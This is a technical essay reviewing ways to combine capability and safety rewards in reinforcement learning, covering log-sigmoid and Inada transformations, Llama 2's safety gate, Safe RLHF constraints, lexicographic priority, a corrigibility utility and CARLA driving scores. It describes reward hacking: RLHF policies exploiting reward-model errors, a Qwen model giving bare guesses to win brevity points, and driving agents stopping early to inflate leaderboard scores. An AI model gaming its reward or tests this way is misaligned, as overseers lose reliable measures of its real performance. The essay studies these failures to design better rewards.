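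The term levels off because log σ(z) can never exceed zero. If people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, then at β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's odds relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01. A reward model is unlikely to distinguish two such answers reliably, so the tenfold increase would mostly reward its errors.

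### Multiplying odds and multiplying probabilities

One of the paper's examples compares two answers. The balanced answer beats the reference 90% of the time on each property. The lopsided answer beats it 99% of the time on one property and 45% of the time on the other, which could be harmlessness.

| Answer | P(helpful) | P(harmless) | Sum of raw scores | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
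| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.99 | 0.45 | 4.60 − 0.20 = 4.39 | 0.45 |

The raw sums tie exactly. A raw score, measured from the reference, is the logarithm of the odds of beating it, so adding raw scores multiplies the odds. The product is 9 × 9 = 81 for the balanced answer and 99 × 9/11 = 81 for the lopsided one. Odds have no upper limit, so an excellent result on one property can make up for a poor one on the other. Adding the transformed scores multiplies probabilities, which can't go above 1. At β = 1, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8. At β = 0.1, it favours the balanced answer by that factor to the tenth power, nearly 400, while the raw sums still tie.

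This result doesn't depend on the independence assumption. The balanced answer is good on both properties at least 80% of the time and the lopsided one at most 45%, no matter how the judgements are related. The assumption matters more for closer comparisons, because an answer with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 could be good on both anywhere from 20% to 60% of the time.

### The 2024 experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used Anthropic's comparisons, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, with half of each set for training the reward models and half for the policy stage. They trained policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, an older algorithm related to GRPO) at many strengths of the KL penalty. They compared the method with a weighted sum of raw scores, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting the best.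 They counted an answer as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by a larger reward model not used in training.

The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model. Close to the starting model, a policy has little room to exploit the reward model's errors, so Wang and colleagues attribute the lead there mainly to the transformed sum requiring answers to be good on both properties. Further away, the raw sum's win rate fell as reward hacking set in, and the gap grew much larger. The team also tested each formula without reinforcement learning, by sampling up to 191 answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest reward. The transformed sum did better there too, so its advantage didn't come only from how PPO learns.

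In separate runs that trained for a single property, the transformed reward also reduced two behaviors that raw rewards had encouraged: formatting helpful answers as lists, and telling users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer.

The win measure suits the transformed method, since both require an answer to reach a threshold on each property. In the sampling test, the method's reference scores were the same medians that defined a win. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models used in training, so it could make the same errors. For the single-property runs, the team added a prompted PaLM 2 model as a second judge, and its judgments matched. The results are good evidence that the method produces more balanced answers, but they come from early 2024 and a model far weaker than current ones.

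For helpfulness, the team also tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the formula for π* predicts, because a constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt cancels out. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference did worse than leaving the scores alone. This version uses zero as the threshold for every prompt, which can be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

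### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero and colleagues proposed a different transformation in 2025. They borrowed it from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how the value of a good changes with its supply. Under these conditions, more bread is always better, but each extra loaf adds less. The value of another loaf falls towards zero as the supply grows without limit, and rises without limit as the supply runs out.

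The transformation has a threshold τ, a slope m for scores at or below it, and a parameter γ for how quickly returns diminish above it:

T(r) = [(r − τ + 1)^(1 − γ) − 1] / (1 − γ) if r > τ

T(r) = m · (r − τ) if r ≤ τ

At γ = 1 the first line becomes ln(r − τ + 1). The slope below the threshold is constant, so the transformation does not satisfy the last Inada condition, which requires the penalty for each further loss to keep growing.

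Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, using the same Anthropic data. They transformed only the harmlessness score and added it to the raw helpfulness score. Of 24 settings, they picked the one with the highest average win rate on validation data (τ = 0, m = 2 and γ = 1) and compared the result with a plain equal-weight sum. They used another language model to judge pairs of answers. In a 2026 workshop version with the same results, they identify the judge as Gemma 2 27B and connect the method to earlier research on reinforcement learning with several objectives.

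| Measure | Win rate, excluding ties | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.75 | 55% |
| Helpfulness | 0.52 | 19% |

The transformed model won about 34% of the harmlessness comparisons, lost 11%, and tied the rest. The model trained on the plain sum had developed some strange habits. For example, when a user asked about hot dog toppings, it wished them a great day and added that it was not a doctor.

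Five of the other settings provide a check on these figures because they have γ = 0 and m = 1, so the transformation just subtracts τ from every score. This shifts every reward by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged, so any difference from the plain sum must come from chance or from the shift's effect on the training algorithm. Yet against the plain sum, these five models had win rates from 0.47 to 0.75 on harmlessness and from 0.51 to 0.67 on helpfulness. One of them, whose only change was to add 3 to every helpfulness score, had win rates of 0.75 on harmlessness and 0.52 on helpfulness, the same as the chosen transformation.

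The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the Inada transformation. The team tested on new prompts, which guards against choosing a setting that happens to suit the validation prompts, but not against a lucky training run. Changing the slope, m, also had erratic effects. With τ and γ both at 0, raising m from 2 to 3 lowered the harmlessness win rate from 0.65 to 0.25, although a steeper penalty should have made the model safer. With τ = 0, γ = 1 and m = 1, the model dodged so many questions that its helpfulness win rate fell to 0.07.

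The two teams also disagree about whether all prompts should share one threshold. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a shared threshold and consider it more principled and scalable than a separate reference for each prompt. Wang's test of the log-sigmoid with a fixed threshold suggests that separate references work better, at least for raw scores whose zero can differ between prompts.

### Trades below the threshold

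Multiplying two scores between 0 and 1 makes each further loss of safety harder to offset as safety approaches zero. Neither transformation does this in terms of raw scores. The table shows how much reward an answer loses when its harmlessness score falls by one point, with scores measured from the reference or the threshold.

| Fall in harmlessness score | Plain sum | Log-sigmoid | Inada (m = 2, γ = 1) |
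|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 2 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| From 0 to −1 | 1 | 0.62 | 2 |
| From −4 to −5 | 1 | 0.99 | 2 |

Well below the threshold, both methods penalize each lost point by a constant amount, as a weighted sum does. The log-sigmoid never penalizes a lost point more than the plain sum. It protects safety only by giving less credit for further gains in helpfulness once helpfulness is above its own threshold. The Inada version doubles the penalty for a safety loss below the threshold, but in the Gemma test it gave full credit for helpfulness, however high it went.

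Three invented answers show the consequences:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Inada | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful, slightly unsafe | −4 | −1 | −5 | −6 | −5.33 |
| Helpful, slightly unsafe | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1.63 |
| Very helpful, very unsafe | 8 | −4 | 4 | 0 | −4.02 |

Under the Inada rule, the very unsafe answer scores highest because its 7 extra points of helpfulness outweigh a safety penalty of 6. A slope above 2.33 would put the second answer ahead, but the very unsafe answer could regain the lead with a higher helpfulness score. The log-sigmoid ranks the second answer first because more helpfulness could raise that answer's total by at most 0.31.

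If the policy finds only the first and third answers, though, the log-sigmoid also favours the very unsafe one. Its chance of beating the harmlessness reference is under 2%, compared with 27% for the unhelpful answer, but the gain in helpfulness outweighs this. A refusal scoring −6 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness would also lose to it, with a total of −6.05. So the log-sigmoid limits what a policy can gain by improving an already helpful answer, but it still allows large safety losses in exchange for making a useless answer useful. OpenAI's direct product allows the same trade, except when the safety score is exactly zero.

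### Later tests of the log-sigmoid

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested the log-sigmoid on a single reward, so their results concern its protection against reward hacking and not its way of combining scores. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared the results with the model before reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the win rates after adjusting for answer length were:

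| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 |
| Sigmoid without the logarithm | 70.8 |

The log-sigmoid prevented the near-total collapse that raw scores caused, but the trained model still did slightly worse than the starting model. During training, its reward kept rising while its win rate fell. But on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, it scored 4.82, slightly above the starting model's 4.56.

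Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should have both an upper and a lower limit. The log-sigmoid has only an upper limit. They recommend the plain sigmoid, which is the probability of beating the reference and always lies between 0 and 1. PPO trains a second network to predict future reward, and extreme rewards make that harder. They found that the sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no such network.

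If a developer with two scores drops the logarithm and keeps adding, an answer that is probably harmful can get the higher reward. An answer with probabilities of 0.99 for helpful and 0.25 for harmless would total 1.24, while one with 0.6 on both would total 1.20. Multiplying the probabilities puts the second answer ahead, 0.36 to 0.25, and keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues didn't test either combination.

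The log-sigmoid also stops acting like a product when each score is only pass or fail. Suppose a pass counts as 1, a fail as 0 and the reference as 0.5. A pass then contributes −0.47 and a fail −0.97, so an answer gets −0.95 for passing both tests, −1.45 for passing one and −1.95 for passing neither. Each additional pass raises the total by the same amount, as in a plain sum, so GRPO computes the same advantages for both.

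Adding the scores without transforming them can fail badly. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 200 tokens. The model learned to give bare guesses about 9 tokens long. It solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 63% when trained on correctness alone. The point for brevity was easier to earn, and Li and colleagues prove for a simplified model of GRPO that any rule that treats two yes-or-no scores alike, and rewards either one alone, ends up favouring the easier one. If the second point were for safety instead of brevity, the model could often earn it easily by refusing to answer.

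## Safety as a gate, a threshold or a constraint

Many developers train models to maximise capability subject to a condition on safety. A gate rewards capability only if the answer passes a safety test. A constraint limits how unsafe answers can be on average. Under strict priority, capability only decides between equally safe options. Developers adopt these rules to prevent trades between the two scores, but the rules usually still allow some trades.

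### The switch in Llama 2

Meta used an early gate to train the chat versions of its Llama 2 models. As it described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness (H) and another for safety (S), both with scores from 0 to 1, and tagged the prompts that might draw an unsafe answer. The reward was

R = S on tagged prompts, and on any other prompt if S < 0.15

R = H otherwise

Meta then rescaled the result, which left the order of the answers unchanged.

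The helpfulness score had no effect on tagged prompts, so a flat refusal could have earned nearly the full reward. However, Meta had mixed 10% helpfulness data into the safety model's training, which made the model better at choosing between two safe answers.

On other prompts, everything depended on the threshold, as these invented answers show:

| Answer to an untagged prompt | S | H | Reward |
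|---|---|---|---|
| Very helpful, just below the threshold | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Very helpful, just above the threshold | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Slightly less helpful, clearly safe | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Flat refusal | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Below the threshold, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a loss of safety. Once an answer is above the threshold, its safety score no longer affects the reward, so the answer with a safety score of 0.16 beats the one with 0.99. An error of 0.02 in the safety score can move an answer across the threshold and change its reward from 0.14 to 0.95.

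In the last row, the refusal passes the safety test but gets a lower reward than the answer that fails it, because the rule compares a helpfulness score with a safety score as if they were on the same scale. A gate that gave every failing answer a reward of zero would avoid this.

The 0.15 threshold also missed 45% of the unsafe responses in Meta's safety test set, although 89% of the responses that scored below it were unsafe. On an untagged prompt, the missed responses would have earned their full helpfulness reward. Gates remain common in other kinds of training, including mathematics and simulated driving, where ending an episode on collision has a similar effect.

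### A limit on average cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the gate with a constraint. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and as unsafe otherwise. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model's score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones, so zero marks the boundary between them, which it does not in an ordinary preference-trained model. In the first round, the sign of the cost matched the safety label 95.6% of the time, compared with 55.4% for an ordinary preference model trained on the same round's harmlessness rankings.

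Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every possible answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they settled for a limit L on the average:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ L

Here R is the helpfulness reward and C is the cost, not the capability score. L was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two.

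They enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ on the cost that changes during training. The policy learns from R − λC, and the multiplier follows

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · (average cost − L)

where α sets the speed of adjustment. With λ at 1 and α at 0.04, the value used in the later rounds, an average cost two points above the limit raises λ to about 1.08, and one two points below lowers it to about 0.92. At any given step, this is a weighted sum with an exchange rate of λ. If the policy can gain more than λ points of helpfulness for one point of cost, the update still favours the trade. The constraint works by raising the price until the average comes down.

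A limit on average cost also allows individual answers to exceed it. With L = 0, a policy whose answers cost −2 in 90% of cases and +10 in the other 10% has an average cost of −0.8, so it meets the limit even though a tenth of its answers are seriously harmful. It could give more harmful answers and still meet the limit if its harmless answers scored even lower costs. Lowering L to −3 rules out this policy, but other policies could still offset harmful answers with harmless ones that score low enough.

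#### Results and the comparison with fixed weights

The team started from Alpaca-7B, an early open model with 7 billion parameters. Over three rounds, the share of its answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations, the model's Elo rating, a score computed from pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, since each round also used new preference data, and from the second round the researchers added prompts that had successfully attacked the model.

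To test the effect of the moving multiplier, they also trained versions on R − νC with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than the moving multiplier did.

This is good evidence that a moving weight is easier to get right than a fixed one, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight would have done as well, because the team tried none between 2 and 5. The moving weight also has an advantage once a model is safe enough. In the third round, when the model already met the limit comfortably, training mostly improved helpfulness while holding harmlessness steady.

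### When no fixed weight will do

Even if the multiplier eventually settles at some value, using that value from the start doesn't always work. In the earlier example, a full answer scores 1.0 on capability and 0.3 on safety, while a refusal scores 0.05 and 1.0. If these are the only two options and average safety must be at least 0.65, the best policy gives the full answer half the time, for an average capability of 0.525.

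As before, one extreme or the other scores highest under any fixed weight except about 1.357, where every mixture scores the same. The constraint therefore singles out a policy that no fixed weight can.

Adjusting the multiplier λ during training only partly solves the problem. When the policy gives too many full answers, λ rises above 1.357, the policy shifts towards refusing, and λ falls again. Safety averaged over the whole run can meet the limit exactly even if the model saved at the last step is well above or below it.

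A KL penalty helps, because it gives each weight a single best policy. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the full answer with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(0.95 − 0.7λ) / β))

where β is the strength of the penalty. Some fixed weight now meets the limit exactly, but the developer has to find it. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the full answer 60% of the time when λ is 1.3 and 43% when it is 1.4, so a rough guess is good enough. At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1, the share is 99% at λ = 1.35 and 12% at λ = 1.36. With a penalty that weak, nobody is likely to find the right weight by hand.

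### How much the moving multiplier helps

*SafeDojo* (2026) tested a moving multiplier on robot arms that have to complete tasks without touching obstacles. The robot's model learns inside a video simulator, so its mistakes break nothing. For each situation it tries 16 sequences of movements. One network scores progress on the task, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step. The cost of a sequence is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. GRPO computes separate advantages for progress and cost, subtracts η times the cost advantage, and adjusts η by

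η_new = η_old + 0.05 · (average cost − 0.2)

without letting it fall below zero.

On one task, the researchers removed the adjustment and, separately, varied the multiplier's starting value:

| Version | Task success (%) | Success without collision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, starting at 0.3 | 60 | 48 |
| Not adaptive | 68 | 46 |
| Adaptive, starting at 0.1 | 46 | 38 |
| Adaptive, starting at 0.2 | 74 | 58 |
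| Adaptive, starting at 0.6 | 36 | 26 |

Without the adjustment, the robot completed the task more often, but it did so with a collision in 22% of all runs, compared with 12% for the adaptive version. The two-point difference in collision-free success is too small to mean much on a single task.

The starting value mattered far more, even though the method is meant to find the weight automatically. This is probably because η can fall by at most 0.01 per update, since cost can't be negative, and training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. A run that starts at 0.6 and ends after 20 updates can't get below 0.4. The final model's average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, so η was still falling when training stopped. In this experiment, the multiplier behaved more like a fixed weight with a slow correction than like an enforced limit.

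In the main simulated test, SafeDojo as a whole still completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% for the best alternative. With the obstacles in new positions, its lead shrank to 0.12 percentage points (49.62% against 49.50%).

#### A limit of zero

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) object to any limit above zero when a violation would be catastrophic. Researchers often allow an average safety cost of 25 per episode on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A nonzero limit may suit wear and tear, but no collision is acceptable when a robot works near people.

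Setting the limit to zero causes problems for Lagrange multipliers. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so the average cost can't fall below the limit and the multiplier can only rise. The policy may stay unsafe for a long time if the multiplier starts low, and a multiplier that climbs too high can't come back down.

At each update, Wagner and colleagues' alternative computes the largest reduction in cost that a small change to the policy could achieve. It then requires only a fraction β of that reduction (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty) and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. They prove that an idealised version ends with the lowest possible cost and, for any β below 1, the highest reward available at that cost, so in theory the choice of β within that range affects the course of training but not the final cost or reward.

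In practice, varying β from 0.6 to 0.9 traded reward against the chance of a violation-free episode at a nearly constant rate across the trained policies. The method was designed to rule out such trades, but its users choose the balance between reward and safety through β, much as they would through a weight.

In the results for one navigation task, setting the limit to zero fell well short of eliminating violations. The reward column assigns zero reward to any episode with a violation, so the measure is itself a gate.

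| Method | Episodes without a violation (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO (β = 0.75) | 68 | 1.6 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 47 | 1.3 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 79 | 0.09 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 86 | −1.3 |

TRPO is a predecessor of PPO. Constrained policy optimisation tries to keep every update within the limit and, when it can't, only reduces cost. It was the safest of the four methods and the worst at the task, but 14% of its episodes still included a violation. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining failures partly to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, and recommend adding separate safeguards when the robot is in use.

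Loosening the limit to an average cost of 15 didn't help the older methods much either. On the easier tasks, they became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but were clearly less safe.

### Strict priority

A lexicographic objective ranks options by safety first and uses capability only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the next letter only when the first is the same. Unlike a constraint, it doesn't require a safety limit to be chosen in advance, because the standard is the safest result available.

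The usual objection to strict priority is that the second score may never count. *Multi-objective optimization* (2022), a general review, points out that a small difference on the top criterion outweighs any difference on the others. Among the three earlier answers, with safety scores of 0.3, 0.85 and 1.0, strict priority picks the refusal even though it is nearly useless. If safety is a decimal number from a reward model, exact ties almost never occur, so an answer scoring 0.991 beats a far more useful one scoring 0.990, although the difference is probably noise.

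The standard reply is to set a threshold. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies an approach in which gains in the highest-priority score stop counting once it reaches a set level. With a safety threshold of 0.8, the partial answer and the refusal tie on safety, and the partial answer wins on capability. The full answer scores only 0.3 on safety, so it can't win however capable it is. The threshold also fixes the odd result in Llama 2's switch, because any answer that reaches the threshold beats any answer that doesn't.

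The threshold then determines which answer wins, as a weight did before. At 0.3 or lower the full answer wins, between 0.3 and 0.85 the partial answer wins, and above 0.85 the refusal wins. The policy cannot trade safety for capability below the threshold, but above it the policy can give up safety for even a tiny gain in capability.

#### Learning a priority order

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that learn such policies. One kind estimates the long-run value of each action on each objective. It keeps the actions whose safety value is within a tolerance τ of the best, then picks the one with the highest capability value. Another kind learns safety quickly and capability slowly, using Lagrange multipliers to stop safety from falling more than τ below the best level found so far. Each update here also follows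 a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that change during training.

Unlike a fixed threshold, a tolerance is measured from the safest available action. If that action scores 1.0, a tolerance of 0.2 admits any action scoring at least 0.8, but if it scores 0.5, the same tolerance admits actions scoring as low as 0.3. Small tolerances also add up over a long task. Skalse and colleagues show that with a tolerance of τ per decision, the total safety loss can reach τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later relative to one now. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 per decision can lead to a total loss of 1 point.

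They compared their algorithms with constrained methods in three simulated environments, with mixed results. In a grid with unsafe squares, one of their algorithms was the safest but earned no reward, an example of the objection in practice. Two others were about as safe as most of the constrained methods and earned more reward than any of them.

The third environment, a busy road junction, was so hard that every algorithm crashed about as often as a driver acting at random. The priority algorithms still learned to earn more reward, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. This is worrying for a safety rule, because an agent that can't find any way to be safer treats its options as equally safe and pursues the task. If the developer had set an explicit limit on collisions, they would at least know that the agent had exceeded it.

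#### Priority through large weights

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a priority order to make an AI system corrigible, meaning it stays open to correction and shutdown. In the simplest version, an assistant can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Its utility has five terms, in order of priority: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing the task.

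U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

Nayebi calls this lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum with carefully spaced weights. The task term lies between −B and B, so it can change by at most 2B. If any side effect costs at least c on the fourth term, one of the conditions is

α₄ / α₅ > 2B / c

This is the same as the earlier condition for a weighted sum to rule out trades, λ > R/δ. With B = 1 and c = 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. Nayebi proves that the best policy then always waits for approval, tells the truth, leaves the switch alone and avoids side effects, and that it does the task as well as it can within those limits.

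The safety terms don't strictly outrank each other, though. With these weights, losing the off switch lowers the score by at most 23 points, while lying lowers it by 44 because truthfulness runs from −1 to 1. An assistant forced to choose would therefore give up the off switch rather than lie. The theorem holds because an assistant that waits can satisfy all four safety terms at once.

Nayebi also bounds the probability of failure when the assistant has to learn the terms from data. The bound is the total error divided by the margins between the weights. Wider margins can lower it only so far, because a larger weight also magnifies any error in its own term. If the learned side-effect score can be wrong by 0.01 and c is 0.1, the bound stays above 40% however large α₄ is. The true failure rate could be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

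The version for many steps has a more serious restriction. It requires every margin to exceed

2γ / (1 − γ) · (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + B·α₅)

The margin for side effects is at most α₄, and the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄ because the weights are in descending order. So the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, and an agent with such a low γ cares very little about anything beyond its current decision. Larger weights don't help, because they raise both sides. The theorem gives good reasons to separate the safety terms and bound the task term, but it doesn't cover an agent planning a long project.

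Nayebi also proves that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a class where the agent can permanently replace its reward with a higher constant and some catastrophic states earn positive reward. The five-term utility is a single number too, so the result depends on these assumptions and isn't an argument against sums in general.

### The temptation to loosen the setting

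Each of these methods requires someone to choose a number: Llama 2's threshold of 0.15, the limit on average cost, the fraction β, the tolerance τ or the gaps between Nayebi's weights. In practice, a looser setting often allows more capability. Some AI safety researchers argue that such settings are unavoidable and that people will be tempted to loosen them. A company close to bankruptcy, a team racing a competitor or someone who hopes that a more capable system will cure a sick child has an obvious reason to do so.

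Developers face the same choice outside the reward formula. More testing before release catches more problems but uses staff and computers that could be building the next model. Nayebi's assistant waits for approval before every action, so a rival that lets its assistant act alone will get more done. On this argument, it makes little sense to reject a safety method for being adjustable, since the alternatives are adjustable too. It is more useful to ask how much capability is lost at the safe setting, because people are more likely to accept a small loss than a large one.

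Critics of this view reply that a low burden on the developer isn't enough. If laws or agreements are to hold developers to a safe setting, outsiders must also be able to check it. The two demands are compatible, but an inspector would need to test the model that produces the safety score as well as read the threshold. A developer could leave the threshold at 0.15 and retrain that model to be more lenient, which would let through more unsafe answers.

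## Multiplied scores in simulated driving

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator whose public leaderboard ranks self-driving systems by multiplying a capability score by a safety score. Each system drives a set of routes through simulated towns, where it has to cope with merging traffic, pedestrians, emergency vehicles and other hazards. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* give the driving score for one route as

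driving score = percentage of the route completed × penalty factor

The penalty factor starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a number below 1. The multiplier is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The leaderboard averages the scores from all routes.

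### Why stopping early raised the score

Each collision with a vehicle removes 40% of the remaining score. To make up for one, the car has to drive 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as far. That means another 7% of the route if it has completed 10%, and another 33% if it has completed half. If collisions come at a steady rate, driving further raises the score at first and then lowers it.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out where the turning point lies. Suppose a car would commit n infractions over the whole route, each multiplying the penalty factor by p. In a simplified form of their calculation, the expected score after a share x of the route is

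score(x) = 100 · x · p^(nx)

which is highest at

x = 1 / (n · ln(1/p))

With ten evenly spaced vehicle collisions, the best place to stop is about 20% of the way along the route, where the score is 7.2. Finishing the route scores 0.6.

Ten collisions is fewer than a good system had at the time. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, measured 1.63 vehicle collisions per kilometre for TransFuser++, which drives from cameras and laser sensors. They used CARLA's validation routes, which average 12.4 km, so this is about 20 collisions per route.

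Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated that the version of TransFuser++ they had trained should stop after 1.18 km, or 11.5% of a typical route, and programmed it to set its target speed to zero after 1.5 km. CARLA ends a route when the car has done nothing for 180 seconds, and the car keeps the score earned so far.

| Version of the same driver | Route completed (%) | Penalty factor | Driving score |
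|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 68.53 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops after 1.5 km | 11.47 | 0.43 | 5.10 |

Stopping early multiplied the score by five without making the car better at driving. On the official test server, the best entry scored 6.9 and completed only 18.1% of the route on average. Zimmerlin and colleagues concluded that all the good entries were stopping early, whether or not their designers had intended it. Cars that crashed and got stuck could also account for some of the low completion.

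The penalty also gives a bad driver little reason to improve. On a completed route, the first vehicle collision lowers the score by 40 points and the second by 24, but the tenth lowers it by only 0.4. As the safety score falls, each lost point of safety takes more distance to offset, but each further collision also removes fewer points. These two effects cancel exactly, so offsetting a collision always takes 67% more distance.

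A weighted sum with a fixed penalty per collision would have a different problem. If collisions happen at a steady rate, the score rises or falls linearly with the distance driven, so the best policy is either to finish the route or never to start. If a full route earns 100 points and involves ten collisions, a penalty above 10 points per collision would make standing still the best policy.

### CARLA's repair

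CARLA acknowledged the problem when it announced version 2.1 of the leaderboard, which took effect in March 2025. Participants had discovered that ending the simulation partway could earn a higher score than trying to finish, and were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their systems. CARLA blamed the exponential form of the penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replace it with

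penalty factor = 1 / (1 + weighted number of infractions)

Hitting a pedestrian adds 1.0 to the weighted number of infractions, hitting a vehicle adds 0.7, hitting a fixed object adds 0.6, running a red light adds 0.4, and running a stop sign adds 0.25. CARLA calls the new penalty linear, but only the sum in the denominator is linear. The penalty factor falls along a curve as that sum grows.

For a single infraction, the two versions almost agree. One pedestrian collision gives a factor of 0.5 under both, and one vehicle collision gives 0.59 instead of 0.6. They diverge as infractions accumulate, as the car with ten evenly spaced vehicle collisions shows:

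| Route completed (%) | Collisions so far | Score under 2.0 | Score under 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 2 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 30 | 3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 5 | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Under the new penalty, a car with a steady collision rate always raises its score by driving farther. The driving score is still completion multiplied by the penalty factor, so the earlier fault came from how infractions accumulated in that factor, not from multiplying capability by safety.

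CARLA's new penalty removed the reward for stopping by making it easier for a bad driver to trade further collisions for progress. A car with nine collisions needed 67% more distance to make up for a tenth under the old penalty, but needs only about 10% more under the new one. Making that trade easier may be acceptable on a leaderboard, where collisions harm nobody and, as Koran and colleagues point out, often lead to a blocked route or a timeout, which lowers completion as well as the penalty factor. A developer who used the same formula as a training reward would have more reason to worry about the trade.

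Stopping can also still give a higher score if the road ahead is more dangerous than the road behind. A car that has driven half the route without an infraction has 50 points. If it is likely to collide with two vehicles in the second half, finishing would probably lower its score to 100/2.4, or about 42.

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, basing the penalty on infractions per kilometre instead of their total number. If infractions occur at a steady rate, the penalty factor then stays the same throughout the route and the score rises in proportion to distance. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) adopted this normalised score for CARLA's long validation routes. Its planner scored 28.6, compared with 61.55 for the hand-written expert program it had learned to imitate.

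### Training on progress times penalties

A leaderboard formula affects how people design their systems, while a training reward acts on the policy directly. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a driving policy on a reward similar to CARLA's driving score. The policy receives the true positions of nearby objects from the simulator, so the work tests driving decisions and not vision. At each time step, the reward is

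reward = progress × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Progress is the percentage of the route completed during that step. Each p is a soft penalty, a factor between 0 and 1 that equals 1 when the car obeys the corresponding rule. The speeding factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. The lane-position factor falls from 1 at the centre of the lane to 0 at the lane marking. If the car is on course to hit something within a second, a factor of 0.5 applies for the next 50 seconds.

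The episode ends if the car collides with something, runs a red light, leaves the road or commits one of a few other major infractions, and the car can then earn no more points. T is an extra penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and is 0 otherwise.

A route contains only 100 points of progress, and a car that drives a stretch badly permanently loses part of that stretch's points. If it drives the whole route at 4 km/h over the limit, it collects half the points. Going faster can't recover the lost points, although the training algorithm values rewards slightly more when they come sooner. Unlike CARLA's penalty factor, a soft penalty reduces only the points earned while it lasts. The car keeps its earlier points, so it has no reason to stop to protect them.

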